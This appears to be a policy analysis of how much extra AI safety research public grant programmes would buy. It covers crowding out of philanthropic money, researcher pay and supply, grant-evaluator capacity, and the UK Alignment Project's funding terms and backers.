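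Grants to small companies can raise pay for reasons other than competition for scarce researchers. *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?* (Howell and Brown, 2019) matched tax records to the applicants for the American energy grants that Howell had already studied. A grant of $150,000, about $22,000 per employee, raised the pay of existing employees by 16% but did not raise the pay of new hires. If companies had been bidding for scarce researchers, new hires should have gained at least as much, and the effect should have been larger in tight labour markets, but it wasn't. Howell and Brown's explanation is that early employees had accepted low pay on the understanding that they would get more when the company could afford it. In their survey, 56% of the 97 grant winners who replied said they used such arrangements.

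Within three years, the average company's extra wages added up to its whole grant, but these companies also hired more people and earned more revenue. AI safety groups whose founders began on very low salaries might spend a first grant in a similar way. An evaluator would be wrong to treat all the raises as waste, because some would be late payment for research already done.

Most of this evidence fits an elasticity of around 1 in the first year or two, rising to between 2 and 5 later. At those values, higher pay could absorb half of a sudden increase in research money, but a third or less of a lasting one.

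### AI safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from 100. The technical workforce therefore grew by about 26% a year, and at that rate would reach about 760 in 2026. Philanthropic funding is on course to more than triple this year. Some of this money covers several years or pays for computing and training, but funding is clearly growing faster than the workforce.

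If the British government spent all $161 million of its pledge on research over three years, and each researcher cost $300,000 a year including equipment, the money would pay for about 180 researchers. That is 30% of the technical field in 2025 and more than the field usually grows in a year.

The supply of junior AI safety researchers probably grows readily with funding. The field is small next to machine learning, and someone who already trains models can switch to it much faster than a student can become a physicist. But new researchers need supervision, and experienced people can each take on only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Although funders can hire senior researchers away from other employers, training a new one takes more than a year.

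Application numbers are weak evidence of which of these limits matters more. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for work on keeping AI systems willing to accept correction, gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round, according to Manifund. The low acceptance rate could mean that good researchers went unfunded, or that most applicants were not ready. The fund is also small, with at least $200,000 promised in grants and prizes for 2026, so it might have turned most applicants away in either case.

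Pay affects where the new people come from. Frontier companies pay partly in shares, and Anthropic's employees alone have pledged an estimated $23 billion of stock to charity. Organisations outside the companies already compete with technology firms for some skills, and the one that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds is advertising for engineers at $250,000 to $350,000. A public institute tied to government pay scales would struggle to match either kind of employer, so it would probably recruit more from universities and nonprofits, where many people already do safety research, than from the companies. But company employees who can sell their shares next year may care less about their next salary, which could help the institute recruit them.

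Hiring someone from ordinary software work adds a researcher to the safety field, but hiring from another safety group does not, so grant reports should include new staff's previous jobs. Without that information, hiring is a poor guide to whether the field has grown, because a single employer can easily attract people at the expense of others. Lehr, an economist who studies inventors' pay, estimated that a company that cut inventors' pay by 10% would lose about 26% of them. Similarly, a safety group that raised its pay a little could fill its vacancies quickly and conclude that there was no shortage, even if every recruit had come from another safety group.

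Sustained funding raises the supply of researchers more than a short burst does. David and Hall point out that American scientists' pay overshot when big government programmes grew and fell back when they shrank, but the people trained during the boom stayed. Fornaro cites evidence that towns the Soviet Union turned into research centres still have more highly skilled workers than similar towns, long after the money stopped. A programme that at first mostly raises pay may likewise leave AI safety with more researchers, though the gain could take years to show.

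### When AI agents do more of the work

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, make the amount of research depend less on the number of researchers. IT之家 reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. A safety group that can hand experiments to agents can spend a grant on computing power and do more research without hiring anyone.

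The earlier formula can include this. Suppose a field spends half its money on people and half on computing, and research needs both in such a way that the split stays constant. The price of computing does not change, because safety groups are small customers in a huge market. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, a 20% rise in spending still adds only 6.3% more researchers, but it buys 20% more computing. Research then grows by

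1.2^(0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5) = 1.129, or 12.9%

That is about twice the growth of the same field without computing, and it equals the growth of a field that uses only people and has an elasticity of 2.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed split of work between agents and researchers. If agents could replace researchers entirely, the shortage of people would stop mattering, and if an expert had to check every experiment, extra computing would soon be worth little. People still have to choose the questions and notice when an agent's result is wrong, and agents may drive up the pay of those who do this well. A nonprofit can rent processors, but it can't buy access to a frontier company's unreleased models. Still, compute credits seem less likely than salaries to displace other people's research, and agents make the credits more useful than they were a few years ago.

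### Are grant evaluators scarcer than money?

Several people in AI safety philanthropy argue that the field lacks people to judge proposals more than it lacks money. Their best evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, whose technical AI safety grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025 as the team tripled. Its staff reported that the distribution of impact per dollar "stayed about the same".

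If that is right, the smaller team was leaving good proposals unfunded because it lacked the time to find and assess them. Normally a funder that more than triples its spending in a year has to accept weaker projects. Spending per staff member also rose by about a sixth.

This doesn't show that the new staff caused the growth. Coefficient may have hired them because good proposals were already piling up, or it may have increased both staff and spending because it expected powerful AI sooner. Coefficient also made the judgement about value itself, before most of the projects had produced results. The result is also weak evidence about the next increase, because funders take the best proposals from a backlog first, and Coefficient's total commitments to AI safety are nearly tripling again in 2026.

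The claim is also about grants, while the earlier evidence is about research. If a grantmaker funds ten groups that then hire from one another, it has spent a lot of money but added little research. Proposals that each promise to hire two experienced researchers can all look excellent individually, even if there are too few such researchers to carry them all out. Evaluators can be scarce too, in which case hiring more of them would expose the shortage of researchers sooner.

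The number of evaluators is also less fixed than it sounds. Coefficient staff estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world did serious evaluation of AI safety grants. By November 2026, Manifund counted 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams alone, so the estimate is either out of date or used a stricter definition. Other funders manage with part-time help:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund used twelve part-time recommenders in its main round this year, about $5 million each. It also gives some 40 people budgets of $400,000 to $500,000 for quick grants.
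- Lightcone Commons has fifteen part-time evaluators for about $45 million. They share a fee of 2%, which comes to at most $60,000 each.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money to fill urgent gaps, has about one full-time employee and expects to give up to $40 million.

These arrangements have drawbacks. The head of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds admitted that this year's process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Lightcone Commons had not published its first results a week after they were due. Many part-time evaluators, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, are also researchers, so reviewing proposals takes some of their time away from research.

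### Would a public agency hire the same few people?

A public agency might hire its grantmakers away from existing funders, because few people have experience in AI safety grantmaking. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation this summer, and the head of the Transformative AI Fund also evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons. If an agency advertised for experienced AI safety grantmakers, most applicants would already be working as grantmakers in the field.

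Suppose an agency planned to give $100 million a year and hired three evaluators from philanthropies. Coefficient's staff attribute $30 million in grants to a new grantmaker's first year. At that rate, losing three evaluators could delay as much as $90 million of private grants, and β for that year would approach −0.9 even though no philanthropy had decided to give less. The philanthropies could still give the money once they found replacements, but the delay would matter to anyone who expects the next few years to be the important ones.

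Public agencies can find grant evaluators outside Coefficient. DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which run AI Forge, already employ research grant managers who can learn the subject. Most science agencies also use university researchers as reviewers, which spreads the work across more people than a few full-time posts would. These reviewers may be slower and know less about risks from advanced AI, and the best-informed of them will be applying for the same money. But they would increase the number of evaluators in the field, which recruiting from Coefficient would not.

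Lower public pay makes it somewhat harder for an agency to poach staff from private funders, but an agency that can't attract experienced people may make worse grants. Public review can also ease the shortage of reviewers at other funders. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has about one employee, helps fund the British institute's Alignment Project and so can support proposals that someone else has already reviewed.

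## Estimate how much research a public programme would add

An evaluator estimates the effect of a whole programme by multiplying the money for each kind of recipient by that recipient's additionality and adding up the results. Suppose a government plans to spend $100 million on AI safety research in one year, less than the $161 million that Britain has pledged to its institute. It gives $50 million to nonprofits, $30 million to universities and $20 million to start-ups. The programme and the split are invented, and a different split would change every total that follows.

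The pessimistic case uses the estimate for American charities and Wallsten's result for publicly traded companies, and assumes no reaction at universities. The optimistic case uses the results for small British charities, for life sciences at American universities, and for the combined company studies.

| Recipient | Grant ($m) | Pessimistic β | Research added ($m) | Optimistic β | Research added ($m) |
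|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | 50 | −0.75 | 12.5 | 0 | 50.0 |
| Universities | 30 | 0 | 30.0 | +0.33 | 39.9 |
| Start-ups | 20 | −1 | 0.0 | +0.075 | 21.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 42.5 | | 111.4 |

The same $100 million therefore buys either $42.5 million or $111.4 million of extra research, a range too wide to be much use to a minister. More than half of the gap comes from the nonprofits, and the charity estimate used for them measures something slightly different from what the minister needs to know.

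### Two corrections

The American charity estimate counts a foundation's dollar as lost even if it goes to another charity, and much of the money displaced in AI safety would probably go to other charities. In a model from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, like-minded donors act as one funder with a shared budget. If an outsider pays for one of their projects, they spend the freed money on the best project that still lacks funding, so all the displaced money would stay in the field. The calculation here uses 80%, to allow for donors who turn to other causes.

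In the pessimistic case, the grants to nonprofits displace 0.75 × $50 million = $37.5 million. If 80% of that, or $30 million, goes to other safety projects, the total rises from $42.5 million to $72.5 million. The start-ups' contribution stays at zero, because a company that spends less of its own money on research is unlikely to give the savings to another safety group. In the optimistic case no money is displaced, so the total stays at $111.4 million.

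The same reasoning can also lower an estimate. If 80% of the $9.9 million that universities attract in the optimistic case came from other safety groups, the total would fall by about $8 million. This adjustment matters less here because some of the money would come from universities' own budgets.

The other correction assumes that a quarter of the added spending raises researchers' pay without buying more research. That share is towards the low end of what Goolsbee's results imply. It corresponds to a supply elasticity of 3, which is reasonable for a programme that runs for several years but high for a single year of spending.

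With both corrections, the pessimistic case is

0.75 × (50 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.2) + 30 + 0) = 0.75 × 72.5 = $54 million

and the optimistic case is 0.75 × 111.4 = $84 million. The gap between them has shrunk from $69 million to $29 million. Even the optimistic case now adds less research than the government pays for.

Each case still assumes that all three βs take their worst or best values together, which is unlikely. GiveWell publishes the 25th and 75th percentiles of its own displacement adjustments to show how uncertain they are, and a ministry could do the same. If each β were equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, half of the results would lie between about $65 million and $73 million. This range is narrow only because the calculation fixes the shares for pay and reallocation, which have the least evidence behind them.

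### Which input matters most

At the midpoint between the corrected cases, the programme adds $69 million of research. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time from that midpoint.

| Input | Range | Research added ($m) | Difference ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of added spending absorbed by pay | one half to one sixth | 46 to 77 | 31 |
| β for start-ups | −1 to +0.075 | 61 to 77 | 16 |
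| Share of displaced nonprofit money that stays in the field | 0 to 100% | 58 to 72 | 14 |
| β for universities | 0 to +0.33 | 65 to 73 | 7 |
| β for nonprofits | −0.75 to 0 | 66 to 72 | 6 |

Pay affects the estimate more than the three βs combined. Its effect ranges from that of a sudden increase in funding, when the supply of researchers barely responds, to that of a lasting increase, when it responds more. If a ministry has time for only one piece of research before launching a programme, it would probably learn most by finding out how many qualified people it could hire, and from where.

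Start-ups come next, although they receive the least money, because some could easily raise it elsewhere and others could not raise it at all.

The nonprofit β, the subject of the longest argument in the literature, affects the estimate least, but only because of the assumption that 80% of displaced money stays in the field. Under that assumption, moving the nonprofit β from −0.75 to 0 changes the estimate by $6 million. If none of the displaced money stayed, the same move would change it by $28 million.

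The range for universities may be too favourable. Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood (2014), in *University R&D Funding Strategies in a Changing Federal Funding Environment*, estimated that each federal dollar attracted 26 cents between 1998 and 2003, while Congress was doubling the NIH budget. Using 26 cents instead of 33 would lower the optimistic case by only about $2 million. But from 2006, when grants were harder to win, the more research-intensive universities kept their research spending stable with money from other sources. If they also did the reverse, withdrawing their own money when they won a new grant, β would be close to −1. The corrected pessimistic case would then fall from $54 million to $32 million.

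That probably reads too much into the result, because universities have more reason to replace lost funding for their existing laboratories than to give up other funding when they win a new grant. The less research-intensive universities kept attracting other funding when they won federal grants, as they had in the earlier study, so the $30 million would probably add more research if it went to them.

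### When would the programme do harm?

Even in the pessimistic case the programme adds research, but it could still do harm if the private grants it displaced were much better than the public ones. When GiveWell values what governments would otherwise have done with their money, it assumes about 75% of the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, and calls that figure a very rough guess. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for AI safety grants. An evaluator can instead calculate how much better the lost private research would have to be for the programme to do more harm than good:

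break-even ratio = public money / (public money − research added)

In the corrected pessimistic case, the break-even ratio is 100 / (100 − 54.4) = 2.2. Of the $45.6 million of lost research, $27.5 million is money that private funders and companies withdraw from the field, and $18.1 million is lost to higher pay. Nearly all of the loss from higher pay falls on private funders because they supply most of the field's money. The programme would do harm if a dollar of this lost research was worth more than $2.20 of the research it funded. The ratio is 3.2 at the midpoint and 6.1 in the optimistic case. Without the two corrections, the pessimistic ratio would be 1.7.

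The formula assumes that the $30 million funders move within the field does as much good in its new use. If the next project on their list is only 80% as good, the field loses the equivalent of another $6 million and the pessimistic ratio falls to 1.9.

Whether the lost private research would be twice as valuable depends on what the public money funds and which private grants disappear. If the government pays for a project that a foundation had planned to support, the project still happens, and the field loses the foundation's least promising grant. That grant is probably worth no more than an average public grant. The ratio could be much higher if public money went to safe, conventional work and the private money that left had supported unusual ideas or groups that criticise governments.

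Differences of this size seem to exist within the field. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Coefficient can typically recommend projects to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. One reason it gives is that Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. Coefficient was trying to recruit donors, so it had an interest in a high figure. If the claim is even roughly right, the programme's effect depends on which funders withdraw. Losing some of Good Ventures' marginal grants would do little damage, but losing the outside donors who pay for work that Good Ventures can't support could do more harm than the public grants did good.

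### A programme five times larger

If every assumption stayed the same, a $500 million programme would add five times as much, between $272 million and $418 million. The assumptions are less likely to hold at that size, because funders might run out of good proposals and have nowhere in the field to move their displaced money. If β for nonprofits fell to −1, none of the displaced money stayed in the field, start-ups still withdrew their own money in full, and universities did not react, only the universities' $150 million would be additional. After the deduction for pay, the programme would add about $112 million of research, or 22 cents per public dollar, compared with 54 cents in the smaller programme's pessimistic case.

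Private funders could also decide that AI safety had become the government's job and cut their giving. β could then fall below its usual floor of −1, because they would be withdrawing money from projects that the government had not funded. If all the philanthropies that Manifund tracks left, the field would lose this year's $1,780 million and gain $500 million, and β would be −3.6. A 28% fall in private giving would be enough to cancel out the programme, and Coefficient alone could cause that by halving its AI safety budget.

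A fall of less than 6% would cancel out the $100 million programme. But a programme of that size gives donors much less reason to think that the problem is being dealt with. Funders with a fixed sum for AI safety would stay in either case. The danger therefore depends mostly on the judgement of a few people, which statistics from other fields can't predict. A ministry planning the larger programme could ask them.

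New donations might also hide a withdrawal. The Next Web reports a projection by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that donors with AI fortunes could give away about $37 billion a year. If 1% of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $370 million a year, which would offset most of a $500 million withdrawal. An evaluator who looked only at total private giving would see a slight fall and might conclude that the programme had displaced very little.

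### Errors to look for in an estimate

Some published estimates of additionality contain mistakes that matter more than any of the uncertainties above. They are usually easy to spot.

One is to apply an average from manufacturing to companies that do not manufacture anything. The optimistic case above does this. It takes its start-up β from Dimos and colleagues, and about 47% of the subsidy estimates in their main collection come from samples that contain only manufacturers. In one version of their analysis, the average partial correlation between subsidies and private research is 0.040. It is 0.039 higher in the manufacturing samples and 0.028 lower in samples of high-technology companies. Adjusting the average for a high-technology company outside manufacturing gives

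0.040 − 0.47 × 0.039 − 0.78 × 0.028 ≈ 0

The calculation uses 0.78 because high-technology samples already make up about 22% of the average, after weighting by study. Only two of the four versions of the analysis found clear differences between high-technology and other samples, so the result is uncertain, but a β of zero for AI safety start-ups is at least as defensible as +0.075. Using zero would lower the optimistic case by only $1.5 million. It would matter far more to a government that used the average as its only forecast and didn't consider that β might be −1. This error can be recognised by a β for "companies" that doesn't specify the industry or the years. All the subsidy estimates in the collection use data from before 2007–08, so they predate the present AI industry.

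Another error is to convert an elasticity into dollars incorrectly. The +0.075 in the optimistic case comes from dividing an elasticity of 0.015 by a ratio of 0.2. Only four of the six subsidy studies gave enough information to calculate that ratio. Multiplying by 0.2 would give 0.003, and skipping the conversion would give 0.015. These errors hardly matter when the elasticity is so small.

They matter a great deal when the elasticity is larger. An evaluator who applied the defence elasticity to AI safety would get a β of +5.7 and conclude that the $20 million for start-ups had brought in $114 million of private research money, more than the government had spent on the entire programme. The easiest way to catch this error is to multiply β by the grant and ask who would supply the money. If nobody can name investors with $114 million to spend on safety research at such companies, the ratio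 is probably wrong.

The most likely error in a government's own publicity is to count partners' money as money the grant caused. When Britain launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) described it as a £15 million project. By February 2026 the fund had reached £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Someone making this error could treat the £15 million as public and the extra £12 million as private, which would give a β of +0.8.

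Both halves of that calculation are doubtful. The project already had private partners at its launch, including Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences, so the £15 million may not all have been public. Some of its backers are public bodies, such as Britain's main research funder and an Australian government department, so their contributions are not private money. Others, such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, exist to fund AI safety and would probably have spent the money on it anyway. OpenAI's £5.6 million is the only contribution with a figure in the announcement. If it were all new money for safety research, and the £15 million were all public, β would be 5.6/15, or +0.37. If OpenAI would have spent the same amount on safety research elsewhere, β would be zero.

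The same error can be larger when partners contribute services. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments" for a British laboratory. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) split the total into £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits and model access from the two companies. Dividing the companies' contribution by the public money gives a β of +2, which would turn a $100 million programme into $300 million of research. But the £200 million is a maximum and is not cash, and the announcement gives no evidence of what the companies would otherwise have done. A single total that mixes public and private money is the usual sign of this error, especially if it begins with "up to".

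## Choose grant terms that limit displacement, and measure the result

A government can't control how Coefficient Giving or Anthropic will react to a grant programme, but it can choose grant terms that displace less private money. The most useful example is the £27 million Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), because three governments and several companies back it and its rules for applicants are public.

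### Matching, and keeping up other income

The fund pays 100% of a project's eligible costs, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a guide for applicants. Applicants may also take money from other funders if they declare it. By Lach's formula, a grant that covers the whole cost can't raise β above zero unless it leads someone to start other work. It can also replace another funder's money. If a foundation had agreed to pay half of a £400,000 project, the applicant could ask the government for only the remaining £200,000, but would have an obvious reason to ask for the full £400,000.

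Andreoni and Payne found that American charities lose donations after winning grants mainly because they stop asking for them. They suggested that governments require charities to match part of each grant with an increase in private donations. If a nonprofit that receives $2 million a year from one foundation won a $500,000 public grant with a 20% match, it would have to raise its private income to $2.1 million, so its director couldn't ask the foundation for only $1.5 million. The foundation would also have a reason to agree, because giving another $100,000 would secure $500,000 from the government.

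The match helps the nonprofit more than it helps the field. If the foundation has a fixed sum for AI safety, the extra $100,000 comes from another safety group. The requirement adds research only if it draws in a donor new to the field or persuades an existing one to give more in total. It also lets existing funders block public grants, since a group that none of them likes can't find a match. New groups without donors would suffer most, and evidence from British charities and American universities suggests that small or little-known recipients gain most from public money. A government could waive the match for a first grant and keep it low afterwards, though nobody has tested what fraction works best in research.

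A government grant can also count toward a match offered by a private donor. Jaan Tallinn's $10 million for Lightcone Commons' first round depended on others giving as much. Manifund lists about $14.3 million in tentative contributions from other private donors, so $5 million from a ministry would not have drawn any additional money from Tallinn.

A milder rule would require recipients to keep their other income from falling. This would address both directors who stop fundraising and foundations that withdraw, but it would also penalize groups for events they can't control. Schmidt Sciences, for example, missed its own summer deadlines for two calls, and under this rule a group counting on that money could have lost its public grant as well. The ministry could instead require recipients to keep applying to other funders and to show it the applications. That would prevent the crowding out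 that happens when recipients stop fundraising, but it wouldn't stop funders from withdrawing.

The Alignment Project's payment terms probably increase displacement. AISI pays monthly in arrears, and in advance only in exceptional cases. The average award is about £450,000, so a one-year project of that size costs about £37,500 a month, and the recipient must cover at least a month of that before AISI pays. A university or a nonprofit with a large philanthropic grant can do this easily. A new group with no donors may not be able to, so the rule favours applicants who already have private money to displace. Paying three months in advance would fix most of this problem, but AISI could lose some money to groups that fail.

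### How large and how long

A small first grant avoids paying for work that other funders would support once the idea has been shown to work. The energy companies Howell studied gained much more per dollar from their first grants than from the larger second ones. But Europe's €50,000 grants had no measurable effect, so the first grant has to be big enough to produce a convincing result. In AI safety, that might mean funding two researchers for six months. At $300,000 a year each, including equipment, they would cost $300,000 (about £225,000), half the Alignment Project's average grant.

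Smaller grants take more time to review, and the field is short of people who can judge proposals. The same £27 million would pay for 120 projects at £225,000 each instead of 60. British subsidy law already limits grants to companies in a similar way, though for reasons unrelated to crowding out. An applicant that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain public grants over three financial years. That makes it harder for a company to rely on grants for its income, as some American firms have done for years.

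The length of a grant affects whom the recipient can hire. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds itself, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. It also preferred projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. When an applicant objected that this left no time to recruit, AISI replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timelines. But a group with five months of money will mostly assign people it already employs. If a foundation was paying their salaries, the grant frees that money for other uses.

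Longer commitments also lose less money to higher pay. Estimates from other fields suggest a loss of £9 million or less out of £27 million, compared with £13.5 million for a sudden increase. The Alignment Project's rules don't help with this, because they exclude training costs and teams are expected to have the necessary skills already. The rules allow salaries for PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, but only for work during the project, which is much shorter than a doctorate.

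With a three-year grant, the government may have to keep paying for a project that has failed. A break clause after the first year limits the loss but also makes it harder for the recipient to promise a new researcher a secure job.

### Work that private funders leave alone

Grants displace the least private funding when they support projects that no one else would have funded, but foundations reject many projects because they are weak. AISI assessed proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. None of these depends on whether another funder would have paid, though AISI asked applicants to explain why they needed the money. Scoring their answers would take little work, but every applicant would write that nobody else will pay, so the ministry would need evidence such as rejection letters.

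UK AISI's awards look mixed on displacement. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One award went to a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are designing rules and incentives for AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are trying to make the training of AI models more predictable. Safety philanthropies are less likely to have been considering researchers who built their careers in other fields, and funding these researchers adds to the supply without taking staff from safety groups. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also won a grant, but it already had philanthropic backers, so its grant is more likely to have freed private money for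 other uses.

### Who paid into the Alignment Project

A pooled fund also blocks displacement, because a foundation that has already paid into it can't withdraw the money when the government's share arrives. Funders can see what the others are supporting, and they need only one set of reviewers. But an unusual idea gets one chance at funding instead of several. Companies that contribute may also gain influence over research into the risks of their own products, although OpenAI said its money would not affect how the Alignment Project selects proposals.

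None of this helps if funders pay into the pool by cutting their own programmes. The table lists the backers named in the UK government's launch announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and those that joined in February 2026. Its last column is mostly inference from what each backer was already doing.

| Backer | Joined | Published contribution | Was the money new? |
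|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and two British research funders | July 2025 | No breakdown | Public money, some perhaps from existing budgets |
| Canada, through the research body CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to C$1 million | Public money, probably moved |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud credits | Unknown, and not cash |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing, no amount | Unknown, and not cash |
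| Schmidt Sciences | July 2025 | None | Possibly moved from its own safety programme |
| Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | None | Probably moved in Halcyon's case |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million | Unknown |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | None | Unknown |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | None | Public money |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | February 2026 | None | Probably moved, as it exists to fund AI safety |
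| Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | None | Renaissance helps to administer OpenAI's gift and may have added nothing |

Outsiders can therefore trace only about £6 million of the £27 million to a named backer. The cloud credits seem to be in addition to the £27 million.

Canada's share is the easiest to trace, and it was probably existing money with a new label. The Government of Canada (2025) announced that its AI safety institute would contribute C$1 million through CIFAR, which reserved the money for Canadian research. Four projects each received C$165,000 for one year, or C$660,000 in total (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Extending all four for a second year would cost more than the promised million. Three of the four lead researchers already held CIFAR chairs, and all four projects belong to a research programme that CIFAR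 was already running. The federal agreement for CIFAR's safety work has a reference number from late 2024 in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* database, so it appears to predate the Alignment Project by more than six months. The projects may still be good, and some might not have happened otherwise, but the C$1 million is poor evidence that the British fund attracted money.

The same question applies to ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research and one of the fund's backers. It had announced a £59 million programme on safe AI the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. If its contribution came out of that budget, a British minister could count the same money twice.

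OpenAI's gift would pay for about 12 average projects, but it may have replaced other spending by the company. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million of its own grants for outside alignment researchers, and it might have run another round if it had not made this gift. OpenAI could resolve the question by publishing what it had planned to spend on outside research before AISI approached it.

Coefficient Giving is not among the backers, so the pool places no limit on the funder whose reaction matters most. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, estimated that Coefficient spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. That category is narrow, but it is the one the Alignment Project supports, and the project started with about $20 million. Coefficient could have left the whole area to the British fund without breaking any agreement.

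In 2023 the US National Science Foundation opened a programme on the safety of AI systems that learn, partly funded by Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient). The foundation's own reviewers judged the proposals. This arrangement may add research even without a new donor if the philanthropy is short of staff, because public reviewers can award money that would otherwise have gone unspent that year. If the philanthropy has enough staff and strict standards, the arrangement adds research only when the reviewers choose projects that the philanthropy thinks are worth the money.

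### Why a leverage ratio doesn't measure crowding in

Ministries often report a leverage ratio, the amount partners contributed for each public pound. This ratio shows what each side paid, but β depends on what partners would have spent without the public money.

| Partner | Would have spent on safety research | Spends on safety research | Leverage ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company new to the field pays £10m into the fund | £0 | £10m | 1 | +1 |
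| A foundation pays in the £10m it had set aside for its own call | £10m | £10m | 1 | 0 |
| A foundation closes its £15m programme and pays in £10m | £15m | £10m | 1 | −0.5 |
| A company stays out, but spends £5m following up the results | £0 | £5m | 0 | +0.5 |

The ratio is the same in the first three cases, although in one of them government money displaced some private money. The partner that stays out adds research but isn't counted in the ratio.

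A ministry can also raise its ratio of partner money to public money by giving less. If partners contribute £12 million, the ratio is 0.8 when the ministry gives £15 million and 2.4 when it gives £5 million. Officials judged on the ratio will look for partners who were going to spend the money anyway, since those are the easiest to sign up.

The leverage ratio would be even stranger for the call for research on multi-agent safety, which studies the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. In 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google.org together offered up to $10 million, in awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. ARIA is the public partner. If it contributed $1 million of the $10 million, the ratio would be 9, and if it contributed $5 million, the ratio would be 1. A ratio of 9 would mainly show that the public share was small.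 By 1 November, the funders had announced no awards. Schmidt Sciences and ARIA also back the Alignment Project, so anyone adding up partnerships has to avoid counting their money twice.

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab has a headline ratio of 2, based on up to £200 million of company credits and support and £100 million from the government. That ratio is hard to interpret until the government says how long each sum has to last, and Stan noted that it gave no period for its own £100 million. OpenAI will provide access to its models through its own Rosalind Biodefense programme, so some laboratories might have received that access without the new lab. The Cabinet Office expects philanthropies to contribute too. If they do, the Cabinet Office could ask each one to state in writing what it has spent on biosecurity in the past two years and what it plans to spend outside the lab. This would cost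 almost nothing and would provide data for measuring displacement.

### When to announce the programme

Announcing a public grant program early gives foundations time to move to other topics and research groups time to recruit, but it can also lead funders to withdraw or hold back money before the grants arrive. Announcing late avoids this because foundations will already have committed their money, but it makes the government more likely to fund proposals that have just found a donor.

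The worst option is probably to announce a programme and then not run it. In February 2026, the UK government promised that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though it expected to run other academic grants. If a foundation had moved £5 million from alignment theory to evaluation because it expected the second round, alignment theory would have lost that money without receiving any public money in return. Applicants who had narrowly missed out may also have waited for the second round instead of looking elsewhere.

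The institute gave no reason on that page. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the fund launched, now leads Resolution, with funding from Coefficient. His move may be unrelated to the second round, but it shows that private money can draw people away from a public programme, as well as the other way round.

The October 2026 package gave too little detail. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) gave no dates for the institute's £120 million or for another £60 million of AI research and procurement contracts. Foundations know that more money is coming, but not which projects they can leave to the government. The government would do better to ask the main funders privately for their plans, then publish the topics, the total and the number of years together. After the announcement, ministers should treat the total as fixed, because funders that expect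 the government to fill any gap have a reason to give less.

### What to record

The evaluation has to start before the first award, because by the time the grants end, reviewers may have thrown away their notes and funders may remember their plans differently.

The agency could get the simplest evidence of displacement by showing its shortlist to the main philanthropies, with the applicants' consent, and asking each which proposals it would have funded and for how much. An independent body should keep the answers sealed until the awards are final, so that they can't influence the choice. Reading all 101 proposals on the Alignment Project's shortlist might take a grantmaker two and a half weeks. At Coefficient's figure of $30 million a year per new grantmaker, that would delay about $1.5 million in grants. Asking only about the 40 proposals nearest the cut-off would reduce the delayed amount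 to about $600,000.

Funders that want the government to pay for more may understate what they would have funded themselves. The evaluator can check their answers by finding out which unsuccessful applicants later found money, and from whom. The Alignment Project turned down 41 applicants who had written full proposals. If 20 of them found private money for the same project within two years, p in Lach's formula would be about 49%, with a margin of error from roughly 33% to 64%. That estimate could be too low, because the 41 were presumably somewhat weaker than the winners. It could also be too high, because the public grants may have freed some of the private money that reached them.

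To go beyond this and estimate β, the agency needs to record three further things:

- Every reviewer's score before the panel discussed the proposal, the final ranking, and the point at which the money ran out. Some of the Alignment Project's backers could apply their own scoring methods, which would blur the cut-off unless everyone also used a common score.
- Each applicant's income for at least two years before the decision and five years after it, by funder, with credits and other gifts in kind listed separately. For university applicants, this should cover the laboratory and not the whole university.
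- Each main funder's planned and actual spending on AI safety, since records from applicants can't show whether displaced money left the field.

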